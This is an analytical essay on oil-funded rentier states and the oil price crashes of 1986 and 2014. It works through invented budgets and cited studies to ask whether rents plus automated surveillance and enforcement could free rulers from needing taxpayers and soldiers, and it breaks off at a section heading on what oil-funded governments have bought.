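# Oil-funded rulers, automated enforcement and the oil price crashes of 1986 and 2014

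## Oil income, rentier states and the two price crashes

A rentier state lives mainly on money from abroad for something its territory happens to hold, usually oil or gas, rather than on taxes from its own people. Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Libya and Algeria are the standard examples. A ruler with such an income can do without most taxpayers, but he still has to pay the soldiers, police officers and clerks who carry out his orders. This need limits what he can do, unless, as some people now fear, machines take over the enforcers' work. The limit is called the fiscal check, and two oil price crashes have tested it in the past half century. In 1986, and again from 2014, the price fell by more than half within months and stayed low for years, and governments that had lived on oil had to decide whom to stop paying.

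### What rent is and how a treasury gets it

Economists use the word "rent" for income from owning a natural resource, as well as for what a tenant pays a landlord. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to find, pump and load onto a tanker, including a normal profit for the company, and a refinery abroad pays $60 for it, the remaining $50 is rent. This rent exists because buyers need more oil than the cheap wells can supply, so the price has to be high enough to keep the expensive wells running too.

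Rent is what remains of the price after costs, so it changes by a larger percentage than the price does. If the price halves from $60 to $30, the rent on a barrel that costs $10 to produce drops from $50 to $20, a loss of 60 per cent. For a country with costs of $25 a barrel, rent drops from $35 to $5, a loss of 86 per cent. The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi (1987, in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*) took the principle from Adam Smith, and opens with the passage in which Smith argues that wages and profits help to set a price, whereas rent is a result of it.

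In most exporting countries the state owns the oil underground. A national oil company sells it and hands over the surplus, or foreign companies pump it and pay the government royalties, a share of the oil and a levy on their profits. Some of these payments are called taxes, but hardly any citizens feel them. By contrast, the political scientist Michael Ross points out in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that farm exports seldom yield rents, that their proceeds go mostly to private growers, and that growing the crops employs many people. A government needs assessors, records, collectors and some degree of consent to tax a million farmers, but to collect oil income it needs an export terminal and a dollar bank account.

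### The theory of the rentier state

Economists in the early twentieth century used the term "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to governments overseas. Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, applying it to states that receive substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. He placed the turning point for the Middle East roughly between 1950 and 1956. Iran's growth after those years had different sources from its growth in the decades before. In his account, Iran's oil revenue had very little to do with what the rest of its economy produced, so the government's income could grow even when output from farms and workshops did not.

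In 1987 Beblawi tightened the definition of a rentier state. Every economy has some rent, but in a rentier state it must predominate, come from abroad and go mainly to the government. Only a few people take part in earning it, while the majority distribute or spend it. Beblawi stressed the foreign origin most. Rent that one citizen pays another only moves money within a country, and someone there still has to produce the wealth, whereas foreign rent can support a country that produces little else. A country that lives on tourism does not qualify if most of its people work for that income.

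The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted the rentier model closely. By Beblawi's figures, oil provided more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and at least 95 per cent of their exports, but employed no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force. Their governments collected virtually no taxes. In Kuwait in the early 1950s, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim had the government buy land from notable families at prices far from market value, which gave those families a stake in the new state. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later copied the method. Ordinary citizens got their share mainly as government employees. Beblawi argued that people who pay no taxes ask for less say in politics.

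His co-editor Giacomo Luciani divided states into those that live off their domestic economies and those that only allocate money from outside. Luciani argued that an allocation state needs no economic policy in the ordinary sense. Gray's *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States* quotes him as writing that "all it needs is an expenditure policy". Luciani later allowed that a fiscal crisis might push such a state towards political reform.

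The picture still largely fits. Daoud (2026), in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, puts Gulf taxes at under 5 per cent of GDP, against about 25 per cent in advanced economies and over 15 per cent in emerging ones, even though several Gulf governments now levy a value-added tax. Iraq is his textbook case. Crude oil makes up 97 per cent of its exports and supplies 90 per cent of state income, and the government employs about 40 per cent of the workforce at twice the private sector's pay. He sees those salaries more as a way of distributing oil money than as a reward for work. If he is right, cutting government wages in Iraq reduces citizens' share of the oil income.

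Ross sorted the claims made since Mahdavy into three routes from oil to autocracy and tested them statistically on 113 states. The first, which he calls the rentier effect, works through the budget. The government taxes lightly, so people have less cause to demand an account of the money; it spends on patronage, which dampens discontent; and it uses its wealth to keep merchants, unions and associations from growing independent of it. In the repression effect, citizens of oil states may want democracy as much as anyone, but oil pays for the forces that stop them. Ross cites Theda Skocpol on the Shah's Iran, where much of the oil money went to the military, and John Clark on Congo-Brazzaville, whose government used an oil boom in the 1990s to build up the army and train a presidential guard. The modernisation effect does not work through the state. In other countries growth brought schooling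 and specialised work, and with them people who could organise and bargain with those above them, but oil can make a country rich without these changes.

Scholars have criticized each of these routes. The idea that taxation leads to parliaments comes from early modern England and France. The Middle East specialist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found little evidence for it in his own region, where heavy taxation had set off revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy. The uprisings of 2011 and 2019 are a bigger difficulty. Clarke (2025), in *The New Rentierism in the Middle East*, points out that mass movements arose in Bahrain, Algeria, Libya and Iraq, where oil money should have kept people quiet. Gray disputes the idea that rent makes a ruler fully independent of society, because even a rich ruler depends on being tolerated and his capacity for repression has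 limits that money does not remove.

Ross wrote about the effects of having oil wealth, not of losing it, but the mechanisms he described also suggest what a crash might do. Patronage and security spending depend on current revenue, while a society's schools and associations develop over decades. A sudden loss of rent should therefore weaken the ruler's patronage and his security forces at the same time, but leave the public still poorly organised to take advantage. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer need not be the same in every country.

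### Break-even prices, reserves and unpaid wages

The trouble a low oil price causes a government depends on its budget. Suppose a government exports a million barrels a day, or 365 million a year, at the $10 cost per barrel used above. It spends $20 billion a year and collects $2 billion from customs duties and fees. Oil has to supply the other $18 billion, or about $49 of rent per barrel, so the budget balances when oil sells for about $59, the government's break-even price.

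The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates such prices for real countries. It also estimates an external break-even price, at which a country's oil pays for its imports and for the money that foreign workers send home. Daoud, weighting the Gulf monarchies by the size of their economies, finds that their external break-even rose from $47 a barrel in 2016 to $64 in 2024. Neither break-even price marks a point of collapse. Governments raise their own break-even price by spending freely in good years, and they can lower it by devaluing, because they earn dollars and pay wages in local currency. After a devaluation each dollar covers more salaries, although those salaries buy less.

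At $30 a barrel the imaginary government above takes in $7.3 billion of rent and $2 billion of other revenue, and is short by $10.7 billion a year. What it does next depends on its reserves, meaning the foreign currency and other savings it can spend. Reserves of $30 billion would let it keep spending at the same rate for not quite three years. Reserves of $100 billion would last more than nine, which may be long enough for the price to recover. With no reserves it must borrow, print money, cut spending or leave wages and bills unpaid. These overdue payments, called arrears, are in effect a forced loan from the people who are owed the money. Governments usually delay payments to building contractors before they delay their own staff's wages.

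Soldiers and police are the last to go unpaid because they have weapons and a chain of command, and because the ruler would send them against everyone else who has gone unpaid. Even without rebelling, they can hurt him by deserting, selling fuel and ammunition, living off bribes at checkpoints, or staying in barracks on the day he needs them. A missed payday also affects a whole garrison at once, so each man knows that the others share his grievance, which makes a mutiny easier to start. Hence the common view that a fiscal crisis becomes dangerous to a ruler when it affects soldiers' pay.

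A ruler may still be able to pay his soldiers after oil prices crash. A government with 200,000 soldiers earning $6,000 a year each would spend $1.2 billion on their wages, or 6 per cent of its budget before the crash and 13 per cent of the income it has left at $30 a barrel. It could keep paying them all as long as it was willing to cut hospitals, subsidies and building projects. Total security spending is higher than the wage bill because it includes equipment and the intelligence services, and published military figures omit part of it. A ruler short of cash can also pay soldiers in food, housing, fuel or land, or let them smuggle. Many soldiers also obey for reasons other than money, such as kinship, sect, belief, or fear of whoever would come next. The need to pay soldiers may therefore constrain a ruler only when income falls very far or his forces are very large.

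### The crash of 1986

High oil prices in the 1970s and early 1980s led to the crash of 1986. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 and the Iranian revolution of 1979 had raised the price of a barrel from about $3 to more than $35. In response, consumers used less oil, power stations switched to coal and nuclear energy, and new fields came into production in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) tried to hold the price up by pumping less. Saudi Arabia made most of the cuts, reducing its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to little more than 2 million in the summer of 1985, while other members sold more than their quotas.

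That autumn the Saudis gave up and raised output to win back customers. They offered refiners contracts that tied the price of crude to the prices of refined products, which protected the refiner's margin and left the seller with the risk. West Texas Intermediate, the American benchmark, averaged about $31 in November 1985, under $13 the following March and under $12 in July 1986. In December 1986 OPEC settled on new quotas and a target of $18, but prices mostly stayed below it. They jumped for a few months after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, then sank to about $13 in 1998. The yearly average did not pass its 1985 level until 2000.

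### The crash of 2014

Brent, the North Sea benchmark, averaged around $110 a barrel from 2011 to 2013. At that price American companies could afford to fracture shale rock for oil, and United States crude output rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to almost 9 million in 2014. Demand in China and Europe grew more slowly than sellers had expected, and Libyan exports partly recovered from the civil war. Brent averaged $112 in June 2014. On 27 November OPEC, again led by Saudi Arabia, refused to cut output, hoping that cheap oil would drive out high-cost rivals.

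By January 2015 Brent was at $48. It recovered a little in the spring, then sank to about $31 in January 2016, the month Iran won relief from international sanctions on its oil. Shale companies cut their costs and proved harder to drive out than OPEC had hoped, and at the end of 2016 OPEC, Russia and several other producers agreed to pump less. The yearly average price did not rise above that of 2014 until 2022.

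Yearly averages for Brent, in dollars of the day and rounded, show the two falls side by side:

| 1986 crash | Price | 2014 crash | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $37 | 2012 | $112 |
| 1985 | $28 | 2014 | $99 |
| 1986 | $14 | 2015 | $52 |
| 1987 | $18 | 2016 | $44 |
| 1988 | $15 | 2017 | $54 |
| 1989 | $18 | 2018 | $71 |

The 1986 crash was worse than the table suggests for countries that bought their imports in Europe or Japan. Each barrel earned fewer dollars, and each dollar bought less because the dollar was falling steeply against the Deutschmark and the yen. In 2014 and 2015 the dollar was rising, which offset part of the fall in the oil price.

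### Why the same fall hurts some exporters more

Volume matters first, because a government's oil income depends on how many barrels are sold as well as the price. A country with idle wells can make up part of a price fall by selling more, as Saudi Arabia did in 1986. A country with ageing fields, or with pipelines cut by war, sells fewer barrels and earns less on each one.

When oil sells for $60, the million barrels a day in the example above yield $18.25 billion of rent a year, which is about $9,100 a head for two million citizens and about $460 for forty million. When the price halves, the small country still has $3,650 for each citizen and the large one about $180. Measures of oil dependence can hide this difference. Ross's index of oil reliance, which divides fuel exports by GDP, is 46 per cent for Kuwait and 45 for Nigeria, though Nigeria has dozens of times as many people. Population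 can also grow while prices are low. Saudi Arabia's roughly doubled in the decades after 1980, and Gray notes that the country's oil income per head never regained the level of the 1970s, even in the boom of 2003 to 2008.

When oil income falls, neighbours that export little or no oil also lose income, because they receive less aid and their emigrants send home less of their wages. Ross cites Laurie Brand's finding that a drop in both during the 1980s led to stronger demands for political representation in Jordan.

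Governments with savings can keep spending for longer after an oil price crash than governments in debt. The Gulf now has four of the world's ten largest sovereign wealth funds, by Daoud's count, and three of them manage close to $1 trillion each. Venezuela, by contrast, had spent its income in the good years before the 2014 crash and borrowed heavily on top, according to *Rentier State Theory 50 years on*, a 2023 review. The review also describes Iraq, which came out of its 1980–1988 war with Iran in a fiscal crisis, with oil still cheap. Saddam Hussein's government sought more oil reserves, and in August 1990 it invaded Kuwait.

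## The argument that rents and machines free a ruler from taxpayers and soldiers

A ruler who lives on rent and keeps order with machines would seem to need nobody's consent. Several writers have worried about such a ruler over the past ten years, but none of them sets out the whole argument. Pieced together from their work, it has four premises:

1. A group of people can limit a ruler only if it can withhold money or force that he needs.
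2. Rents bring in the money, so he does not have to bargain with taxpayers.
3. Machines supply the force, so he does not have to keep armed men willing.
4. Nobody else can withhold anything that he needs.

If all four premises hold, the ruler no longer needs any group's cooperation. The first premise is a simplification, because rulers also restrain themselves for the sake of religion, law or their reputation abroad, but it suits an argument about the worst kind of ruler.

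Heather Roff, who writes on the politics of military technology, came closest to making the whole argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression*, a 2016 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. She started from the theory of the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues that every leader depends on a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps him in office. He keeps that support by giving them goods, which is easier if he has free resources, meaning foreign aid or other income he gets without effort. Roff asked what would happen if he could cheaply watch and coerce these people instead. He would not need to give machines status or raises, and he might frighten the coalition itself into supporting him. She thought the outcome would depend on the type of regime, its technology and its access to free resources. She did not ask what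 would happen to the machines if those resources shrank.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose influence as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over their work. They expect that AI could replace citizens as taxpayers and in the security apparatus, and they cite rentier states as the precedent. They also note that even autocrats need some popular support, or at least acquiescence, to govern effectively.

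### Rents in place of taxpayers

The claim about taxpayers holds well enough when oil prices are high. A government that gets 90 per cent of its budget from oil loses little if its citizens refuse to pay tax. It is harder to establish whether this makes the ruler freer. Ross found that oil exporters tend to be more autocratic than other states. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism*, instead compared each country with its own past and found no link between growing dependence on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy. Defenders of Ross's result replied that the link was absent only until the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the rent, so governments could hardly live on it.

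Part of the disagreement is over what the "resource curse" means. Smith and Waldner explain in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that some scholars mean that oil makes a regime less democratic, some that it keeps existing autocracies in place for longer, and some that it promotes political stability in general. An argument about a ruler who already has power needs only the second claim.

Even if oil does help rulers last, the reason may have little to do with tax. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and survive, draws on the idea that rich people fear democracy less when they can move their wealth abroad, because voters know that heavy taxes would drive it away. An oilfield cannot move, so the people who control it stand to lose it to a majority that wants a larger share. On this account, a Gulf ruler resists elections because he stands to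 lose control of the oil, and he would resist them even if he needed his citizens' taxes.

Rulers who do not need taxes differ widely in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on what governments would owe their citizens once AI does most work, quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a little over $8,000 of resource rents per head between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by one autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the money. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the output of AI systems, overlooks this difference when it lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among rentier states where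 most citizens live in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to the threat of revolt, which pushes autocrats to build welfare states. Omanis therefore had leverage over a sultan who did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that such leverage would survive advanced AI, because a ruler who had given in could return to repression later, surveillance would let him spot nearly every serious threat, and cheap autonomous drones might make an armed rising hopeless. If they are right, machines would free the ruler from his citizens in a way that rent alone does not, since rent only spares him from collecting taxes.

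A price crash also brings back the need for taxpayers. If a country of ten million people lost $18 billion a year of oil income, its government would have to raise $1,800 a person in taxes to replace it, from people who have never filed a return. Most rentier governments instead cut wages and subsidies, which doesn't require a tax office but costs their citizens just as much.

### AI as the rent

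Drago and Laine focus on AI rather than oil as a source of rent. They expect AI to resemble oil in three respects: it takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies and states will control it, and governments that tax those companies will need little money from anyone else. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country, whereas Norway gets about 30 per cent of state revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent. Drago and Laine would take a shift from the OECD pattern towards the Saudi one as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had begun. Companies and governments would then gain nothing by educating or employing people and would stop doing so.

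Drago and Laine think this curse would be stronger than the oil kind, because AI keeps improving and a country cannot run out of it. But oil prices crashed in 1986 and 2014 because there was too much oil, and AI prices could crash for the same reason. They themselves expect the price of skilled work to drop steeply once machines can do it, since anyone with enough computers can run another copy of the system. If several companies sold equally good systems, competition would push the price down towards the cost of chips and electricity, leaving little rent for a government to tax.

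A crash in oil income and a crash in AI income would leave a ruler with different resources. A ruler whose oil income halves has to find dollars for his machines, while one whose AI companies lose customers has idle data centres that he could use for surveillance. This is speculation, since no state yet lives on AI.

### Machines in place of armed men

Roff supports the claim about force by arguing that people make poor instruments of terror. They are corruptible, insincere, jealous and fickle, so a ruler has to keep satisfying the ones who do his violence. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an April 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument from military history. It repeats a standard account in which armoured horsemen favoured autocracy, since few people could afford to be one, and gunpowder favoured democracy by making large numbers of ordinary men valuable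 again. The essay suggests that mass-produced smart weapons may now undo that. States may find that robot soldiers follow orders human soldiers would refuse, that dissenters are cheap to identify and destroy, and that control of automated infrastructure matters more than taxes from a broad labour force. The essay compares such weapons to police whom empires recruited from a different ethnic group so that they would feel less for the people they beat. Machines would give any ruler enforcers with that distance, and they could not be bribed.

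The historical part of the argument is weaker than its prediction about machines. One reader of the essay objected that longbows, pikes and guns had broken the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, centuries before mass democracy. Von Knebel finds little relation across countries between an armed population and democratic government. Libyans owned about 15 guns for every hundred people in 2007, but the rebels of 2011 still needed NATO air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Von Knebel finds better support for a link between the vote and mass armies, because most European countries passed universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments had to ask millions of men to fight. But those men were conscripts facing a foreign enemy, and few oil rulers have had to bargain with a mass army of that kind. They depend on professional police and guards to keep order at home. The prediction about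 machines can be right about these police and guards even if the story about knights and riflemen is wrong.

For now, machines replace only some of the men. Palladium's *War by Other Means*, an article on automated warfare in Ukraine, describes a future in which machines do the fighting and people move to the rear to maintain, refine and train the machines. A commenter on Roff's post had imagined a police version of this. Riot-control robots might need many remote operators, but fewer than there are riot police today. The operators would sit in a few buildings, unarmed and out of danger, with a digital record of everything they did, and a handful of armed loyalists could watch over them all.

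A smaller force also changes the cost of loyalty. If 20,000 operators and technicians replaced 200,000 soldiers, a ruler could pay each of them $50,000 a year for $1 billion in total, and could probably keep paying them through a deep crash. But each of them would matter more, because a government can train a replacement rifleman in a few months and may need years to replace the engineer who understands its drone network. The premise that he does not have to keep armed men willing should therefore be weakened to say that he would have to keep fewer people willing, most of them unarmed.

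### Machines without loyalty

Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, reached the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), which predates the LessWrong essay by about half a year. He argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Their strength is a security apparatus that answers to nobody else, and he thinks autonomous AI weakens that apparatus from inside. Such states rule by threatening people, but they cannot threaten a program. An AI agent that acts against the regime does not fear prison and cannot confess. It can only imitate the motives on which strong states rely, such as honour, sacrifice and devotion to the nation or the party, so "'machine loyalty' will, in human terms, be no loyalty at all". Hackers abroad can also reach it, and the same technology leaves the ruler with more citizens who have no work and less reason to support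 him.

How much of this applies to automated enforcement depends on the machine. Veitch has in mind agents built on language models, which make their own decisions and can copy themselves elsewhere. A camera that matches faces against a list cannot change sides. A ruler does not need such a machine to be loyal as long as it obeys, and Roff and the LessWrong author expect him to like its lack of feeling. Loyalty matters in people because it keeps some of them at their posts when the pay stops or they hate an order, but such a machine receives no pay and cannot hate an order.

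The argument that outsiders could subvert machines more easily than soldiers is stronger. An enemy has to win over 200,000 soldiers in small groups, and some will report him. One flaw in the software of 10,000 drones could let him disable them all in a night or turn them against the ruler. The ruler can still punish the people who wrote and maintain the software, which gives him some protection, but he then still has to manage people by fear and reward.

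### Oil workers and a hostile population

The hardest premise to defend is that nobody besides taxpayers and soldiers can withhold anything the ruler needs. The oil industry employs few people, but they can cut off the rent by striking. In the autumn of 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut output from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million, while the Shah still had around 400,000 men in his armed forces. He left the country in January 1979. Automating the oilfields might reduce the threat of strikes, but it would be hard to pay for during an oil price crash.

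People who live near the wells also have power over a ruler. Readers of the LessWrong essay argued over whether robots could guard mines against a population that hates the government. One held that no number of robots could do it unless the ruler was ready to kill or drive out the inhabitants, because insurgents choose where to strike and can deny him most of what an area produces. Another said the disagreement depended on whether the ruler was ready to do that. Location also matters, because a ruler can guard an offshore platform with a few patrol boats, but a pipeline may cross hundreds of kilometres of farmland. In the 2000s armed groups in the Niger Delta shut down a sizeable part of Nigeria's output by attacking pipelines and kidnapping staff, although Nigeria had one of the largest armies in Africa.

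### Four ways a price crash can hurt a ruler

Oil workers and villagers can hurt a ruler at any oil price. A price crash adds other dangers, and machines would affect each of those differently.

| What the crash does | How it can bring him down | What machines would change |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcers go unpaid | They desert, sell their weapons or mutiny | Remove most of the danger, though operators and technicians still need pay |
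| Cuts bring people into the streets | Enforcers refuse to put the protests down | Remove the refusal where machines can do the work; the protests remain |
| Allies lose their share | Generals, ministers or clan leaders back a rival | Remove little, and may make a coup easier or harder |
| Lenders and suppliers gain a hold | They set conditions or stop deliveries | Increase the danger |

Automated enforcement is best suited to preventing desertion, the danger people usually have in mind when they talk about the fiscal check, because drones do not desert when a ruler falls months behind on his bills. But even well-paid men can refuse orders. A conscript or policeman who has received his wages may still have a brother in the crowd whose salary the government has cut, and he may think the crowd is right. More money does not reliably prevent such refusals, so machines would give a ruler obedience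 that he cannot now buy, provided they were good enough at controlling crowds and he was willing to give the orders.

A ruler shares the rent directly with his allies: commanders with import licences, relatives who run state companies, tribal leaders with a monthly allowance. When the rent halves, he has to take something from them or give them a larger share of what is left. Roff thought that a ruler might intimidate his allies with machines instead, but somebody close to him has to control the machines. If that ally lost his share of the rent and kept control, he would be more dangerous than a colonel with one regiment. Drago and Laine think the net effect of automated armies on coups is uncertain. Control is in fewer hands, so a plotter needs to win over fewer people, but the ruler can write the permissions into code, which a plotter may find harder to get round than an officer's sense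 of duty. Von Knebel, by contrast, lists a military advantage from AI among the things that could make coups less likely.

A price crash gives foreigners leverage over the ruler because he needs dollars. Lenders can ask him to cut subsidies, publish his accounts or hand over future oil. Suppliers can ask for payment in advance, and relying on machines makes him need more from them, including the machines themselves, spare parts, batteries, software updates and satellite links. Few oil states can make these at home. An analysis of more than 200 battles fought between 1970 and 2020, published by the University of California's conflict institute, IGCC, found that states dependent on oil and gas rents suffered more casualties than their adversaries, even when they were richer and spent more on each soldier. Its explanation is that rents push up wages and the exchange rate until local factories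 cannot compete. Supply may also be concentrated, since China makes 90 to 98 per cent of the permanent magnets in drone motors and actuators, according to Vision of Humanity.

### An invented budget

Whether any of these dangers becomes serious depends first on how much of its income the government spends on security. A government that exported one million barrels a day at a cost of $10 a barrel, and had no other income, would earn a rent of $32.9 billion a year at a price of $100 a barrel. If the price halved to $50, the rent would fall to $14.6 billion, and security spending of $5 billion a year would rise from 15 to 34 per cent of the government's income.

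The lost income is $18.25 billion a year, so reserves of $30 billion would replace it for about 20 months, after which the ruler would have to cut spending. If this had happened in January 2015, when Brent was at $48, the money would have run out in the autumn of 2016, when the price was back at roughly the same level. If he kept the reserves for his security forces alone, the money would last six years even if he sold no oil.

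The ruler can cut all spending in proportion, which reduces security to $2.2 billion and costs his soldiers more than half their money. Or he can pay the enforcers first and divide the rest. Soldiers then receive their full wages, while spending on everything apart from security drops from $27.9 billion to $9.6 billion, a loss of about two thirds. Low oil prices alone would make him miss the soldiers' wages only if the price fell below about $24 a barrel, the point at which the entire rent would just cover the $5 billion security budget.

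Small changes in the assumptions make his position a good deal worse:

| Case | Rent per year | Security share | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash, $100 a barrel | $32.9bn | 15% | $27.9bn |
| After the crash, $50 a barrel | $14.6bn | 34% | $9.6bn |
| After the crash, cost of $25 a barrel | $9.1bn | 55% | $4.1bn |
| After the crash, output halved | $7.3bn | 68% | $2.3bn |
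| After the crash, security costs $10bn | $14.6bn | 68% | $4.6bn |

Debt does similar damage. If the government owed foreign lenders $4 billion a year, that payment and the security budget would together take 62 per cent of its income after the crash, up from 27 per cent before it.

Even in the worst of these cases, the rent still covers the security budget. A ruler who pays his enforcers first can usually pay them, and the losses fall on everyone else, such as teachers, pensioners, building contractors, and families who live on subsidised bread and fuel. Soldiers would go unpaid against the ruler's wishes only if several problems coincided, such as high costs together with lost output or large debts. They may also go unpaid because he chooses badly, or because he or his commanders steal the money.

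If this is right, a ruler who pays his enforcers first has less to fear from desertion than from protests over his other cuts and from paid soldiers who refuse to fire. Machines would then matter most where soldiers would refuse because of conscience or family. But if soldiers went unpaid and left during the crashes of 1986 and 2014, the older worry about wages deserves more weight.

### When the currency falls

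The sums so far are in dollars, but soldiers spend local money. Suppose the local currency is the dinar, a dollar bought ten dinars before the crash, and the government lets the rate slide to twenty. The $14.6 billion of rent, worth 146 billion dinars at the old rate, is now worth 292 billion. That is not far below the 329 billion the government had before the price fell, so it can still meet most of its old payroll in dinars.

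A security force that costs 50 billion dinars a year, all of it for local pay and supplies, cost $5 billion at the old exchange rate. With pay unchanged, it now costs $2.5 billion, or 17 per cent of the rent, almost the same share as before the crash. A machine force that started with the same $5 billion budget might spend 60 per cent of it in dollars, on imported equipment, parts and software. That $3 billion stays the same, while the other $2 billion, for local wages and electricity, falls to $1 billion. The machine force now costs $4 billion, or 27 per cent of the rent, and its cost in dinars has risen from 50 billion to 80 billion.

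Devaluation therefore makes soldiers cheaper but angrier, and the advantage of machines, which remain expensive, is that they do not mutiny. How angry the soldiers become depends on how much they spend on imported goods. If imports take half of a soldier's household budget and double in price, his cost of living rises by half and his wage buys a third less. The ruler can regain the soldiers' goodwill by raising military pay by half, which makes them as well off as before the crash. The force then costs $3.75 billion, still less than the machines.

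This result does not depend on the particular numbers. After the currency has halved, fully compensated soldiers cost the same as machines if the imported share of the soldiers' spending equals the dollar share of the machines' costs. If the soldiers import less than that, they cost less. Soldiers are probably cheaper in a country that grows most of its own food, but may not be in one that imports nearly everything. Foreign mercenaries who insist on being paid in dollars cost as much as before, and they can leave.

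A ruler who already owns machines can put off buying new ones for a year or two, until the parts wear out, while soldiers expect their wages every month. The yearly totals don't show this advantage.

Some governments prefer not to devalue, because imported food would cost more and the wealthy would rush to move their savings abroad. If a ruler keeps his currency fixed to the dollar, his soldiers' pay does not fall in dollar terms. Both forces still cost him $5 billion, and he has to make the whole saving by cutting other people's salaries.

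## What automated enforcement can do in 2026 and who is paid for it

No government keeps order at home with a machine force like the one in that example. Oil-funded governments own thousands of cameras, software that recognizes faces and number plates, and small drones, and they employ people to act on what the machines find. Enforcement takes six steps: watching, identifying a suspect, deciding what to do about him, reaching him, using force if he resists, and detaining him. In 2025 and 2026 machines did much of the watching and identifying and some of the deciding, while police, soldiers and guards still did most of the rest.

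### Watching and identifying

Surveillance cameras still need paid staff to watch the footage. *Watch the Watchers* (Azpúrua and Puyosa, 2026), a study of surveillance in Venezuela, reports that the country's police and emergency network, VEN911, had 3,920 working cameras and 26 control centres in June 2025. The interior minister claimed about 7,000 cameras that December. If one person could watch 20 camera feeds at once, and each post needed five people to cover nights, weekends and holidays, 7,000 cameras would need 1,750 watchers.

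Software reduces the number of people needed to watch cameras by raising an alert when it detects something unusual. An official in Guayaquil estimated that following the city's 13,000 cameras by eye would take thousands of people, so the city's contract covers analysis as well as cameras, according to *Telconet, al borde de una multa por sistema de vigilancia*, an article on the Ecuadorian news site Primicias. The software also raises false alarms. Primicias' *Tras dos años, la videovigilancia con inteligencia artificial de Telconet* reports that it can mistake a wave of the hand for someone aiming a revolver.

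Machines can also match faces in a crowd against a list. In October 2025 London's Metropolitan Police switched on 15 fixed cameras in a shopping district in Croydon. According to Biometric Update's *Bedroq wins £263K contract for Met Police fixed facial recognition cameras*, which draws on the supplier's own account, the cameras led to more than 170 arrests within six months, or about one for every 35 minutes they ran. That implies they ran for only about 100 hours, presumably when officers were close enough to make the arrests.

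Governments have used the same method against protesters. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in different countries, including Sfera, the face recognition system on the Moscow metro. The authorities introduced Sfera for paying fares. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and many past protesters reported that officers arrested them before big public holidays, when no protest had begun.

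In Venezuela the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, said in July 2025 that street cameras had played a key part in identifying people who protested after the 2024 presidential election. Azpúrua and Puyosa are unsure how much of the national network can recognise faces. They are surer about Los Teques, a city near Caracas, where the mayor has shown off software from the Chinese company Hikvision that recognises faces, reads number plates and counts people. Even without such software, police can compare old recordings with their files if they have time.

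### Deciding whom to pursue

Software that selects suspects can be much cruder than the cameras that supply its data. Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang combine camera images, medical records, phone data and electricity use in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Sania and colleagues found that the platform selected people for detention by simple rules, some based on signs as vague as a change of facial expression.

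The Israeli military's Lavender system, which recommended targets in Gaza, had an error rate of about 10 per cent. Officially, analysts checked each name against legal criteria, but according to investigations cited by Sania and colleagues, they spent about 20 seconds on each one and checked only that the target was male. At that speed, one analyst could approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift, about 144 of them wrongly. A ruler with such a system would still need people to approve the names, but a few dozen could do work that once took thousands of detectives.

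### Reaching people, using force and detaining them

After the software has produced a name, someone usually has to go and find the person. In Lubango, in southern Angola, cameras helped the police find a car stolen in Luanda, and officers then seized it, the journalist João Katombela reports. Dubai's newest police car, which the force developed with the Chinese carmaker BYD, detects wanted people and vehicles with cameras facing every direction. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE-made smart patrol spots wanted people* (2026), it still carries officers, and its systems help find the patrol nearest to an incident. Venezuela's crackdown of August 2024 relied on a phone app through which people informed on their neighbours, and on Telegram groups that published the names of suspects. Officers then went door to door and arbitrarily detained about 2,400 people. At least 25 people died.

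Machines can do more of the work if the aim is to kill. In Ukraine both armies attack with huge numbers of small drones. Pilots control most of them, but some can stay locked on a target for the last stretch without a pilot. Police have less use for such weapons. Officers in Dallas killed a gunman in 2016 with a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives, but most police work consists of moving, searching and arresting people who have to stay alive. A ruler willing to kill his opponents from the air could therefore automate more enforcement than one who wants to put them on trial. Venezuela's security forces fly commercial drones at night over protest areas and the homes of opposition figures, which gathers information and frightens people.

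Prisons need guards, cooks and drivers, and Venezuela still held at least 759 political prisoners in March 2026. Electronic tags would let a government confine some people at home, but the tags can be broken. Ecuador bought 4,000 in 2016 from the China National Electronics Import and Export Corporation (CEIEC), a state-owned company that also built Venezuela's camera network. According to Primicias' *Seguridad*, 2,895 were later out of order, mostly because their wearers had destroyed them, and a contract that the government could not close with CEIEC held up repairs.

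### What oil-funded governments have bought

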